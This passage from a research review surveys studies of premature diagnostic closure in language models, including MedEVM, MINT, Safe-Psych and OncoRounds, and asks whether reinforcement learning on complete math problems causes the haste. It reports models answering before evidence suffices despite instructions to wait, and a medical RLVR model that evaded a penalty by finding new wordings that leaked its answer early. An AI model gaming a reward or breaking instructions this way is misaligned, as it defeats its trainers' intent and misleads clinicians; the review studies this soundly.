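Medical training may encourage doctors to expect a definite answer. *How and When Should Clinical Reasoning Be Taught in Undergraduate Medicine* (2025), a systematic review, describes a course that used simulated patients to teach final-year students about complex and uncertain cases. The students often became disheartened when they couldn't reach a clear diagnosis, and they fixated on finding a definitive solution. Their teachers suspected that earlier simulations had led them to expect textbook patients. If they were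 right, some early closure in doctors is a habit learned from tidy cases, similar to the complete-case hypothesis for language models. The course wasn't designed to test this.

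## Whether language models close early in diagnosis

Early commitment is easier to measure in language models than in clinicians, because researchers can decide in advance how much evidence a case requires, reveal it a piece at a time, and record when the model commits to a diagnosis in every case. In most such tests, models often commit too early, but the rates vary widely, and some capable models make the opposite mistake and never answer.

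### Committing before the evidence is sufficient

The most precise of these tests is MedEVM, in which Feng and colleagues gave models ten candidate diagnoses and revealed each case one observation at a time. In one case, a 56-year-old man has slowly lost hearing in his right ear. The first eight observations cover his earlier ear surgery, the appearance of his eardrum, his hearing tests and the muddy, clay-like material that surgeons found in his middle ear. Only the ninth, branching fungal threads seen under the microscope, rules out every candidate except a fungus ball.

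Three language models (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6) independently marked the point in each case where the evidence became sufficient, and the researchers kept only the cases where all three marked the same point. Five graduate researchers with medical backgrounds then reviewed a sample of 200 cases and judged the annotations accurate in 94% of them.

The table shows when nine models answered with thinking mode off, as a percentage of the 1,050 cases. The number after some names is the model's size in billions of parameters.

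| Model | Too early | At the right turn | Later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 79 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35 | 37 | 10 | 18 |
| Qwen3-235B | 50 | 38 | 7 | 5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 41 | 43 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37 | 46 | 9 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 25 | 27 | 11 | 37 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16 | 44 | 7 | 34 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 17 | 44 | 8 | 31 |

The smallest model, Qwen3-8B, was right in 10.4% of the cases it answered early, about the same rate as random guessing among ten options. When Feng and colleagues allowed two turns of leeway, the models still answered too early in 9% to 96% of cases, so small errors in marking the right turn to answer don't explain the results.

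The standard is strict, though, because the evidence had to exclude all nine alternatives, which on average happened only at observation 21 of about 26. A doctor can reasonably commit sooner if one diagnosis is very likely and missing the others would do little harm. But the models had instructions to wait until only one candidate remained, and they broke those instructions by answering early even though there was no penalty for waiting.

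*Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026) describes a test called Safe-Psych, which uses 1,048 anonymized notes from a Romanian psychiatric hospital. The researchers divided each note into as many as five sections, starting with the presenting symptoms and adding the patient's history and examinations. Two psychiatrists marked the earliest section at which a diagnosis was justified. They agreed on the section in 94% of the cases they both considered sufficient for a diagnosis. Where they disagreed, the researchers used the earlier section, which favors the models.

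When the prompt just asked for a diagnosis, the models gave the vast majority of their diagnoses too early, and these were less accurate than diagnoses given on time. In cases where the psychiatrists wanted more than the first section, Claude Opus 4.6 asked for more information more than half the time, GPT-5.4 about a quarter of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash less than a tenth. The prompt didn't mention waiting or asking for more information, so the models may have given some of the early diagnoses more because they were told to than because they misjudged the evidence.

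### Models that never answer

The larger and newer models in MedEVM committed early less often than the smallest ones, but several of them often failed to answer even after seeing the whole case. Claude Opus 4.8, which Feng and colleagues tested separately, was the most extreme example. It answered too early in 11% of cases and never answered in 60%, so it got only 34% right overall.

This waiting doesn't always reflect careful judgment. At each turn, the model sees its own earlier actions, which after twenty turns may be the word "wait" twenty times. Feng and colleagues suspected that this repetition influenced the next decision, so they showed models only their two most recent actions, along with all the patient's evidence. In a sample of 200 cases, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate of never answering fell from 39.5% to 1%, and Claude Opus 4.8's fell from 56% to 36%.

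In a version with the shortened record and a different response format, DeepSeek answered too early in 71% of the cases, compared with 25% in the main experiment. Claude answered too early in 28.5% and got 75% right. The format of a conversation can therefore change how often the same model answers too early, so a single rate is weak evidence of how the model would behave in another system.

### Asking the question last

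*Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines the effect of withholding the question so that models can't answer early. Its test, MINT, uses 1,035 cases from five sets of medical exam questions and teaching cases. In one version, the model sees the question and answer options first, then the evidence in pieces. The prompt tells it to wait until it has enough information, and it can revise its answer later. In the other version, the model sees the question only after all the evidence.

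The table gives accuracy for four of the eleven models on the 600 cases from MedQA, a set based on US licensing exams. Med42-70B is adapted to medicine.

| Model | First answer, question first | Final answer, question first | Question last | Whole case in one message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7% | 93.2% | 91.2% | 94.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 76.5% | 94.8% | 95.0% | 95.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 61.4% | 88.8% | 86.0% | 90.0% |
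| Med42-70B | 38.5% | 68.3% | 79.0% | 86.3% |

The models' first answers were much less accurate than their answers to the whole case, and putting the question last recovered most of the lost accuracy. Across the five sets, Med42-70B answered in 99.9% of cases when it had seen only the question and the options, before any clinical information. GPT-5-mini did this in 5.9% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 3.7%.

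The best-known result from MINT is that models gave over 55% of their answers within the first two turns. The abstract presents this as a finding about models in general, but the paper reports the figure alongside results for GPT-5-mini alone. Of these early answers, 18.5% were wrong. Some of the early answers were probably justified, since exam questions often contain a strong clue near the start, but MINT doesn't mark when the evidence became sufficient.

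Early answers also did less lasting damage than the first column suggests. GPT-5-mini had corrected nearly all of its early mistakes by the end, so it didn't anchor on them, and its final accuracy was about the same as when the question came last. The commercial models changed wrong answers to right ones about ten times as often as the reverse. Laban and Hayashi found that models relied too much on their earlier attempts. The result here is more hopeful, perhaps because a list of options makes it easier to switch. Med42-70B, however, did worse when the question came first, even after all its revisions.

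In practice, a model may revise its diagnosis too late to help. If a doctor discharges a patient based on the model's first answer, a better answer after the next test result may go unread.

### Findings that trigger an answer

Some kinds of evidence seem to prompt an answer more than others. Fang and colleagues moved the laboratory results to different points in ten-turn conversations with GPT-5-mini and kept everything else the same. When the results came at turn 2, the model gave its first answer at that turn in 75% of cases, compared with 14% when they came at turn 5 and 8% when they came at turn 10. The turn 2 rate was 88% for diseases that doctors diagnose mainly from laboratory tests and 45.5% for others.

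These numbers make the contrast look larger than it is. The model had often answered by turn 5 (in nine-turn conversations, its first answer came at turn 3.7 on average), so later laboratory results often couldn't trigger a first answer. The sample also looks small. Fang and colleagues had 249 cases with laboratory findings, but every percentage here matches a sample of 36, with 25 cases of one kind and 11 of the other. Answering after a laboratory result also isn't necessarily a mistake, since the result may be decisive.

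In a larger experiment, Feng and colleagues shuffled only the observations that came before the decisive one. This changed the outcome in 29% to 53% of cases, depending on the model. An outcome counted as changed if the model gave a different diagnosis or answered in only one of the two versions. Shuffling should affect models that answer early, because it changes what they have seen by then. But some outcomes also differed when the model waited for the decisive observation in both versions and held nearly the same beliefs about the ten candidates. This happened in 6% to 21% of cases for every model except Qwen3-8B, which rarely waited that long.

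The headline figures overstate the effect of order, at least for some models, because they also reflect general instability. Changing only which letter stood for which diagnosis altered the outcome in 10% to 29% of cases, although letters carry no medical information.

Feng and colleagues also added an invented finding to 318 cases to test whether it would mislead models. In the case of the fungus ball, it was a pressure test suggesting ordinary fluid behind the eardrum. Each finding had a weaker and a stronger version. When the finding came early, the stronger version lowered accuracy by up to 27 percentage points more than the weaker one. A misleading finding inserted just after the decisive evidence also made the correct diagnosis 4 to 18 points less likely to rank first at the end. An early decision can't explain this drop, because the researchers measured beliefs in separate conversations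 where the model had not yet answered. So even models that waited for every result would sometimes misjudge how much each one mattered.

### Asking for too little, or for the wrong things

Braitsch and colleagues let the model choose which evidence to see next, unlike MedEVM, Safe-Psych and MINT, where someone else chose. Their blood-cancer test, OncoRounds, has 20 difficult cases that a hematologist wrote from scratch. Each case has three rounds, covering the first outpatient visit, the hospital workup and the final classification of the disease. The model can request one piece of evidence per turn, and at the end of each round it gives a diagnosis, a list of alternatives and a treatment plan.

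The 32 models requested fewer items as the case went on.

| | Outpatient visit | Hospital workup | Final classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average requests | 7.5 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Share of available information obtained | 56.8% | 56.7% | 25.7% |
| Diagnoses fully correct | 48.7% | 44.6% | 41.6% |

In the last round, several models made only one or two requests before answering and never looked at the genetic results that determine treatment. Models that obtained more of the available information tended to score higher overall (a correlation of 0.69). This fits search satisficing, though better models might both request more information and reason better. Braitsch and colleagues didn't test doctors on the same cases, and nobody marked which items were necessary. A good hematologist wouldn't order everything available, so obtaining 57% of the information might be reasonable. Not looking at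 the genetic results is much harder to defend, because the task is to classify a leukemia by its genetics.

The evidence for anchoring in OncoRounds is weaker. When a model's first diagnosis was wrong or only partly right, its last diagnosis was still not fully right 66% of the time. But later rounds required a more specific answer. "Acute myeloid leukemia" could earn full marks early on but only partial marks later, when the answer had to include the genetic subtype and risk group. For the same reason, half of the diagnoses that were right in the first round got a lower mark in the last. A model that kept the correct disease but didn't add its subtype wasn't anchoring in the usual sense, because it hadn't ignored contrary evidence.

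The abstract goes further and calls search satisficing, anchoring and premature closure the dominant failure modes. This claim rests on a review of 1,008 written reasoning traces from 17 models. The reviewer was Claude Opus 4.6, which was also one of the models tested, and it found an error of any kind in only 89 traces (8.8%). The three biases were the most common labels in those 89. The list of errors it used left out incomplete workups because the researchers measured those separately. So there is fairly good evidence that models gathered too little information, but much less evidence that premature closure was visible in their reasoning.

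More than nine in ten traces met a published threshold for good clinical reasoning, but the models' average overall score was only 56%. This mismatch is plausible, because a model can discuss the available findings sensibly in its trace without ever mentioning the test it failed to order.

Asking more questions would not always improve a model's diagnosis. *CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on simulated patients with one to four conditions each. The model could ask up to 20 questions before naming all the patient's conditions. No model found the exact set in more than 10% of consultations. The models tended to fix on the condition that the opening symptoms suggested and keep asking about it, much as a doctor who has found one fracture may miss another.

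However, when Kesmen and colleagues had the models keep asking questions, the models mostly added wrong diagnoses. In a set of respiratory cases, GPT-5.6 asked more questions than a simple decision tree but learned less from them. Which questions it asked was a bigger problem than when it stopped. Even with the full record, GPT-5.6 found the exact set of diagnoses in only 11% of cases from one source and 21% from the other.

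In OncoRounds, Braitsch and colleagues found that the list of alternative diagnoses was the weakest part of every model's answer. The Mass General Brigham study of 21 models, published in *JAMA Network Open*, also found that the models' lists were poor. A poor list makes premature closure more likely, because a model can't rule out a disease it hasn't considered. But a model can give a poor list without stopping too soon, and the Mass General Brigham study didn't test when models would stop, because the researchers decided when each stage ended.

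### Questions with no right answer

Handler and colleagues measured premature closure differently, by removing the correct option from 495 multiple-choice questions drawn from two sets of medical exam questions. The prompt allowed the model to abstain if no option fitted. Five leading models chose a wrong option about 70% of the time, with rates from roughly 54% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 81% for Claude Opus 4.7.

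This is a poor test of premature closure because the description of the patient is complete, so the model can't stop gathering evidence too soon. The model has to notice that the correct answer is missing from the list. If it picks the closest option, it may be following the exam convention that one option is always right, or it may have misread the case. Accepting an answer that the evidence should have excluded resembles premature closure, but the result is better evidence about abstention.

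Their open-ended questions are closer to the clinical problem. They used 861 conversations from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. The models answered inappropriately in 21% to 45% of these, averaging 30%. The average rises to about 42% without the 250 conversations that had enough information for a direct answer to be appropriate. In a separate set of 191 messages that physicians wrote to provoke unsafe answers, the average was 78%.

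These rates depend on a broad definition of closure. When a question lacked context but showed no sign of danger, any direct answer without a clarifying question counted as premature closure. In the published example, a patient describes recurring hand tremors, and Grok 3 replies with a detailed differential diagnosis, some interim advice and a recommendation to see a doctor. Asking for more detail might have been better, but the reply lists many possible causes without settling on one, which is nearly the opposite of premature closure in the usual clinical sense.

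GPT-5.4 was both a tested model and the main judge, and it had the lowest rate on the HealthBench conversations. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, agreed with it fairly well (kappa = 0.69) but was also a tested model.

### Telling models to wait, and making them

Handler and colleagues tested the easiest remedy, which is to tell models to abstain unless they are highly confident that an option is correct. On the questions with no right answer, the average rate of choosing one anyway fell from 70% to 48%. Four of the five models lost only about one percentage point of accuracy on ordinary questions. The fifth, Grok 3, had the largest drop in wrongly chosen answers but became noticeably less accurate on ordinary questions. A similar instruction reduced inappropriate answers by 4 to 8 percentage points on the HealthBench conversations and by 9 to 20 points on the provocative ones, where every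 model still answered inappropriately more than half the time.

When Presacan and colleagues told models to diagnose from psychiatric notes only with sufficient evidence, early diagnoses became much less common and timely ones more common, but many patients never got a diagnosis. Even when they had the complete note and were allowed to abstain, most models still gave a diagnosis in over 60% of the cases that psychiatrists considered insufficient. Mistral 3.1 did so less often, but it also refused to diagnose nearly 60% of the cases with enough information. Only about one note in ten was insufficient, so the error rates on those notes are less certain. The instruction seems to have made models more reluctant to diagnose in general, but not much better at recognizing when they should.

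Feng and colleagues reran every case that a model had answered too early, this time blocking any answer until the decisive observation arrived. The model could then answer or keep waiting. Accuracy on these cases rose by 30 to 48 percentage points. Forced waiting corrected 33% to 51% of the outcomes and turned 2% to 6% from correct to incorrect, including some where the model now never answered.

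Over all 1,050 cases, the gain depended mainly on how often the model had committed too early. Qwen3-8B gained 45 points and the two Kimi models about 5. The experiment shows that early commitment caused many of the errors in this test, but the intervention isn't a practical remedy, because someone must already know when the evidence is sufficient. Holding back the question, as in MINT, has the same limitation. It also means that waiting carries no penalty, whereas in a clinic another test may cost money, hurt the patient or delay treatment.

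A more practical version, which Feng and colleagues call a harness, checks each proposed diagnosis instead of relying on a known stopping point. The model first consults a collection of findings that distinguish similar diseases, compiled from other case reports. It then either proposes a diagnosis or waits for more evidence. A second call to the same model reviews whether the evidence supports the proposed diagnosis over the alternatives, and must quote the relevant passages from the patient's record. A program confirms that the quotations are exact. If the diagnosis fails this review, the model has to wait.

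| Model | Correct, alone → with harness | Too early, alone → with harness | Never answered, alone → with harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34% → 85% | 11% → 11% | 60% → 8% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 60% → 78% | 50% → 20% | 5% → 3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 61% → 76% | 50% → 15% | 3% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43% → 68% | 22% → 18% | 39% → 1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 51% → 63% | 36% → 14% | 16% → 6% |

All five models improved. Kimi and the two Qwen models gained mostly because they less often committed to a diagnosis early. Claude gained almost entirely by answering more cases, and much of that gain came from the change of format. In the sample of 200 cases, the new format and shorter record alone raised Claude's accuracy from 37.5% to 75%, and adding the reference collection and reviewer raised it to 86.5%.

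In this table, Kimi-K2.6 working alone answered too early in 50% of cases, compared with only 17% in the main experiment. Feng and colleagues don't explain the difference. The comparison within each row is still informative, but it would be unwise to use these figures to rank models by how often they answer too early.

### How general the behavior is

Models committed to a diagnosis early in exam questions, published case reports and psychiatric notes, and in the blood-cancer cases they gathered too little information before deciding. They included small models, leading commercial models and models adapted to medicine, from both American and Chinese developers. Medical training did not prevent this, as Med42-70B was the quickest to commit in MINT, and Presacan and colleagues found that two medical models rarely requested more information and were among the least accurate.

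But language models don't always commit early, though they often do. In MINT's nine-turn conversations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 first answered at turn 6.5 on average, and MedGemma-27B, another medical model, at turn 7.2. Several models in MedEVM missed more diagnoses by never answering than by answering too soon. The failures of the newest models in these studies, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, looked least like simple haste. Those models date from mid-2026, and their successors may behave differently.

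None of these studies tested doctors on the same task. They show that models often stop before the point researchers chose, but not that models do so more often than doctors would.

### Whether missing knowledge explains it

Many models diagnose well when they have all the evidence, which suggests that they don't answer early because they don't know the diseases. GPT-5-mini got 95.5% of the MedQA cases right when it saw the whole case, but only 76.5% of its first answers were right when the evidence came in pieces. In MedEVM, models that had not yet answered when the decisive observation arrived gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 70% to 86%.

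That last figure leaves out the cases a model had already answered, which may have been the hardest for it. Feng and colleagues therefore took the cases a model had answered early and wrongly and showed it the evidence up to the decisive observation in a fresh conversation. It now ranked the correct diagnosis first in 49% to 78% of these cases, depending on the model. So in roughly half or more of these errors, the model could have recognized the disease if it had waited. The rest could reflect missing knowledge or poor reasoning. Consistent with this, forcing models to wait still left 17% to 44% of the affected cases without a correct answer.

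In the chest-pain test by Wu and colleagues, models also often failed the same cases when they had the full record. Small models fail this way most often. Qwen3-8B got only 56% of the cases it had answered early right when it was forced to wait, compared with 83% for Qwen3.8-27B.

Knowledge of which findings distinguish similar diseases is separate from knowledge of each disease, and it also affects when a model stops. In the sample of 200 cases, removing the reference collection from the harness raised Qwen3.8-27B's rate of early answers from 15% to 47%, while removing the reviewer raised it only to 19.5%. This resembles the result of the Brazilian trial, in which residents who had practiced comparing similar diseases were harder to mislead. A model may stop too soon because it fails to identify a particular alternative that is still possible.

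Knowledge doesn't account for all of the benefit, however. When Feng and colleagues replaced the relevant pages with randomly chosen ones, accuracy was only about one point higher than with no pages. Yet the share of cases answered early and wrongly fell from 26% to 12.5% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 39.5% to 17% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Pages about unrelated diseases can't have given the models much information about the patient. They may have led the models to consider other diagnoses, or changed the prompt in a way that made an answer less likely.

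## Whether the effect carries from checkable tasks to diagnosis

Ordinary RLVR makes several small models less willing to abstain, and many models commit to a diagnosis too early, but the reduced abstention may not explain the early diagnoses. To test for a link, researchers would have to change a model's training on mathematics or code and see whether it then commits to diagnoses sooner. Nobody appears to have published that experiment. The closest evidence comes from comparing trained models with thinking mode on and off.

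### Thinking mode in MedEVM

Feng and colleagues reran seven of their nine models on the 1,050 MedEVM cases with thinking mode on. The table shows results for six of the seven, in percent. Accuracy covers only the cases a model answered.

| Model | Too early, off → on | Accuracy, off → on | Calibration error, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99.1 → 99.7 | 10.9 → 11.3 | 65.4 → 89.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.6 → 99.7 | 30.5 → 12.0 | 78.0 → 90.1 |
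| Qwen3-32B | 35.3 → 99.6 | 59.2 → 13.9 | 55.0 → 87.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 49.7 → 99.6 | 55.4 → 17.3 | 66.9 → 86.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 36.6 → 94.1 | 72.9 → 36.8 | 31.3 → 74.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24.6 → 97.3 | 70.5 → 28.5 | 36.8 → 39.7 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash had been the least hasty of the seven, but with thinking on it answered too early in nearly every case. Even with two turns of leeway, the models answered too soon in 85.5% to 98.4% of cases. The first four models in the table were right 11% to 17% of the time, and random guessing among ten candidates would be right 10% of the time, so they must usually have answered on very little evidence.

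For the Qwen models, the calibration figures add little to the accuracy figures. Feng and colleagues measured the probability a model gave each diagnosis after it had written its reasoning, which by then had probably settled on one. In the Qwen models, the leading diagnosis was on average more than 99 percentage points ahead of the runner-up. When a model almost always gives its answer a probability near 100%, its calibration error is roughly its error rate. DeepSeek's figures are more informative. Its leading diagnosis was only about 36 points ahead and its calibration hardly changed, yet its rate of early answers rose more than any other model's, so it apparently answered early without high confidence.

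### What else changes with the setting

This is a large effect in diagnosis itself, but it isn't an effect of training, because the same parameters produce the answers in both modes and any reinforcement learning a model has had applies to both. RLVR could still plausibly be responsible if it shaped the written reasoning in particular, since its influence would then show most when the model reasons in writing. But developers also teach models to reason by having them imitate worked examples, and this comparison can't separate the effects of the two kinds of training.

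Feng and colleagues otherwise controlled the setup fairly carefully, keeping the cases, the candidates, the order of the evidence, the random seed and the rule for when to answer the same. But the prompt for the ordinary mode forbids the model to write out its reasoning, while the prompt for thinking mode permits it. A change like this could matter a lot, since a new response format and a shorter record of past actions had sharply raised DeepSeek's rate of early answers.

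A model may also treat each turn as a complete problem. The prompt describes the task as choosing from a closed list and "not a real clinical workup", and includes an instruction to answer once the model can exclude the alternatives. Given one symptom and ten options, a model that reasons at length might eliminate options until one is left, a strategy that works on exams. It could learn that habit from training on complete mathematics problems, or from exam questions and worked solutions in its pretraining text.

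Other tests suggest that thinking doesn't make models hasty in general. In *DeclineCraft*, six Qwen3 models abstained correctly more often with thinking on. *CLEAR* (2026), which tested 17 models on medical questions, found that written reasoning had small or inconsistent effects on abstention. Those models were poor at abstaining anyway. Given a choice between one wrong answer and asking for help, they asked for help only 36% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. However, those questions presented all the evidence at once, so the problem with thinking mode may depend on evidence arriving over many turns.

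### Overreacting to new findings

A second piece of evidence comes from comparing how reasoning models and ordinary ones revise a diagnosis. Script concordance testing, which medical schools have used for decades, gives a short description of a patient and a working hypothesis, then adds a new piece of information. The test-taker says whether the new information makes the hypothesis more likely, less likely or neither, and how strongly. The score depends on how the answer compares with those of an expert panel. For the man with the painful foot, an item might propose neuropathy and add that the foot has no pulse, which should make neuropathy a much less likely explanation. Another might add that he recently changed jobs, which should not affect how likely neuropathy is.

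Liam McCoy and his colleagues assembled 750 such questions from ten collections. Their preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, compared four models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians on these questions. GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model, scored 63.6%. The reasoning model o1-preview scored 58.5%, although it usually beats GPT-4o on other medical tests.

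The team published a larger version with ten models in *NEJM AI* in 2025. According to PcMed Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, a summary for clinicians, OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o (63.9%), o1-preview (58.2%), DeepSeek R1 (55.5%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (52.1%). Of the four reasoning models listed, only o3 outscored GPT-4o. The models matched or beat students on several of the exams but not senior residents or attending physicians.

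The models' errors are more relevant than their ranking. The reasoning models overused the strongest ratings. About 30% of the questions added information that should have made no difference, and The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds* reports that the models treated it as significant about 90% of the time. McCoy told The Gateway that this was a particular weakness of the newer reasoning models. The University of Alberta press release *Doctors still outperform AI in clinical reasoning, study shows* (2025) attributes some of the overconfidence to recent changes meant to improve reasoning.

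Overreacting to evidence could produce early diagnoses even in a model that commits only at high confidence. Suppose a disease starts at a probability of 30%, the model commits to a diagnosis at 90%, and each supporting finding should double the disease's odds. The model should then need five findings. If it instead multiplies the odds by five each time, it will commit after two, when its estimate is about 91% but the correct probability is about 63%. Instructing such a model to wait for high confidence wouldn't help much, because its confidence rises too quickly.

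None of the models in this study had to decide when to stop, so the link from strong ratings to early diagnosis is an inference. GPT-4o and o1-preview also differ in more than reinforcement learning, and o3, which also reasons at length, scored highest. Another possible cause, according to the Gateway, is that developers tune models to give confident, helpful responses. Training a model to explain its thinking may make it less flexible, as PcMed Project suggests, but a comparison of finished models can't establish this.

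### Medical models trained on exam questions

Some researchers have applied RLVR directly to medicine, so their results do not depend on transfer from mathematics. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model, Med-RLVR, on about 10,000 licensing-exam questions. Partway through training, the model began to commit early, opening its written reasoning with the answer and shortening the rest. Asked about a man with itchy, watery eyes, it wrote one sentence naming ketotifen eye drops as the most appropriate treatment, then chose that option.

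The researchers tried to penalize this behavior, but the model found other wordings that revealed the answer early. They saw similar patterns in a 7-billion-parameter model. They write that nobody had reported this in mathematics or code, and suggest that a short list of options makes the shortcut possible. Later in training, the model returned to fuller reasoning, though it still used the shortcut on some questions. It never began checking its own answers, which models trained on mathematics sometimes do.

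They also tried penalizing wrong answers, which slightly lowered accuracy and led the model to give the answer away early more often. This isn't evidence against the view that the terms of the reward determine the model's behavior, because the model had no way to say "I don't know". If it has to answer, a penalty for errors lowers the expected score of every option without changing which option is best, so the penalty can't train the model to hold back.

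In *Beyond Distillation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the same approach on a larger scale. They trained AlphaMed with GRPO on 19,178 exam questions, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. The 8-billion-parameter version's score rose from 58.7% to 76.2% on US licensing questions and from 13.0% to 22.1% on MedXpert, a much harder set. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that all six of their tests used closed questions. Neither team measured whether the training made the model more or less likely to wait for evidence, or to say that it had too little.

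AlphaMed would be a convenient model for testing this. It differs from the Llama model it was trained from by a single known stage of reinforcement learning, so comparing the two on MedEVM would isolate the effect of RLVR on medical exam questions.

One study did measure abstention after training of this kind. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, used GRPO to train two small models on questions from Indian medical entrance exams. A right answer scored 1, a wrong one −1, and "I don't know" a value *r* that they varied. Answering pays on average when the probability *p* of being right satisfies:

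*p* − (1 − *p*) > *r*, which means *p* > (1 + *r*)/2

| Score for "I don't know" | Confidence needed to answer | Granite 2B abstained | Qwen3-4B abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

Before training, both models abstained about 7% of the time when allowed to. Granite got 47% of the questions right when it had to answer them all, and it switched from answering to abstaining between the thresholds of 37.5% and 50%, about where a model that treats every question alike would be expected to switch. Qwen3-4B was more selective. When the score for abstaining was set highest, it was right on about 82% of the questions it still answered, compared with 67.5% of all questions before training.

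The test had only about 100 questions, so these shares are rough. Still, training with checkable rewards produced models that ranged from never abstaining to always abstaining, depending on one number in the reward. This favors the view that the effect depends on the terms of the reward, at least for abstention on medical exams. The questions included all the information needed to answer them, so "I don't know" meant that the model lacked knowledge. Nobody tested whether a model trained to admit this would also wait for a missing test result.

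### What training on mathematics changes elsewhere

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the best-controlled comparison of how far the effects of mathematics training reach. They trained copies of one base model, Qwen3-14B, on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned through GRPO, which rewarded correct answers. Two others learned by imitating a larger model's solutions, one using solutions written in that model's thinking mode and the other using solutions written in its ordinary mode.

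| Test (percent) | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Imitation, thinking | Imitation, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 | 77.2 |
| Medical exam (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 | 35.0 |
| Writing code (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 | 23.5 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 | 41.4 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics slightly improved the medical score, while imitation slightly lowered it. Huan and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning changed the model's internal activity and word choice less than imitation did. On mathematics, the words it affected most were logical connectives such as "but" and "so".

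On this evidence, something learned from mathematics affects performance in other subjects, so a habit of answering rather than waiting could spread too. But if reinforcement learning disturbs a model's other behavior less than imitation does, it would probably do less damage to a habit of waiting, if the model had one. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) similarly reports that in models trained only on mathematics, reinforcement learning preserved other skills better than supervised training did, and gains outside mathematics were limited.

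How far the training carries over also depends on the task and the model. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training on mathematics raised average scores on puzzles from 9% to between 21% and 24% but made models worse at code, the opposite of what Huan and colleagues found for code. *When Domains Interact* (2026) found that logic and puzzle skills barely responded to training in other subjects, while science responded somewhat. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), the largest models got worse at a type of logic puzzle as their training on mathematics went on. Because these results are mixed, an effect seen in mathematics may be weaker in diagnosis or may not appear there.

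These studies all measured performance, but a model can become more accurate and more hasty at the same time, so evidence about confidence and willingness to answer is more relevant. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* describes "attempt inflation", in which models with stronger RLVR try to answer far more factual questions. The reverse can also happen. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, models that learned to refuse unanswerable mathematics problems also began refusing factual questions.

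Confidence also rises with this training. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that the average confidence of Qwen3-8B with thinking off rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during RLVR, and varied less between answers. Damani and colleagues rewarded a model only for right answers, and its stated confidence was 85% to 100% on every set of questions they tried, including subjects it hadn't trained on. It looked well calibrated on one set of commonsense questions only because they were easy enough to justify high confidence.

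*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also reports their AUROC, a measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. On unfamiliar subjects, it was 0.54 before training and 0.50 afterwards, which is no better than chance. With the reward for honest confidence, it was 0.68. If a model's confidence is about 90% for every answer, it can't help decide whether to order another test. However, AUROC was almost as low before training, and the training questions covered general knowledge, so this isn't evidence about training on mathematics.

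### An experiment that could settle the question

The study by Huan and colleagues is a good template. Researchers would start from one model, train several copies of it in different ways, and run every copy through a diagnostic test that marks when the evidence becomes sufficient, such as MedEVM. At least four copies are needed:

- One gets reinforcement learning on complete mathematics problems, with credit only for right answers.
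- One gets the same training, but some problems lack a necessary fact and the model earns credit for noticing.
- One imitates written solutions to the complete problems, for an equal amount of training.
- One gets reinforcement learning with random scores.

The copy with random scores is a test of whether the training procedure itself changes behavior regardless of the reward, for example by making the model's outputs more uniform. The copy trained by imitation is a test of whether further training on mathematics is enough to change behavior. The three views predict different changes from the starting model's rate of early diagnoses.

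| Training | Checkable rewards cause it | Other causes dominate | The terms of the reward decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete problems | Rises | About the same | Rises |
| Some incomplete problems, with credit | Still rises | About the same | Falls |
| Imitation | About the same | About the same | About the same |
| Random scores | About the same | About the same | About the same |

If the copy trained by imitation also became hastier, that would support the complete-case hypothesis, which attributes haste to training on problems that supply all the facts. But this design can't fully separate the effect of complete problems from that of a reward that ignores abstaining, because the second copy differs from the first in both respects. A fifth copy could separate them. It would practice gathering evidence on problems with missing facts, which it could request without penalty, but like the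 first copy it would earn credit only for right answers. If it learned to wait before diagnosing, the cause of the haste would be the complete problems, not the reward.

The starting model limits how large an effect researchers could measure. Qwen3-8B already answers too early in 99% of MedEVM cases, so training could not raise its rate by much, while Qwen3-32B with thinking off starts at 35%, so its rate could rise or fall. With thinking on, every Qwen model tested has a rate close to 100%, and researchers would have to measure how many observations too early each answer came. A base model trained only to predict text might also fail to follow the format at first and then learn it during reinforcement learning, so every copy should first get the same brief instruction training.

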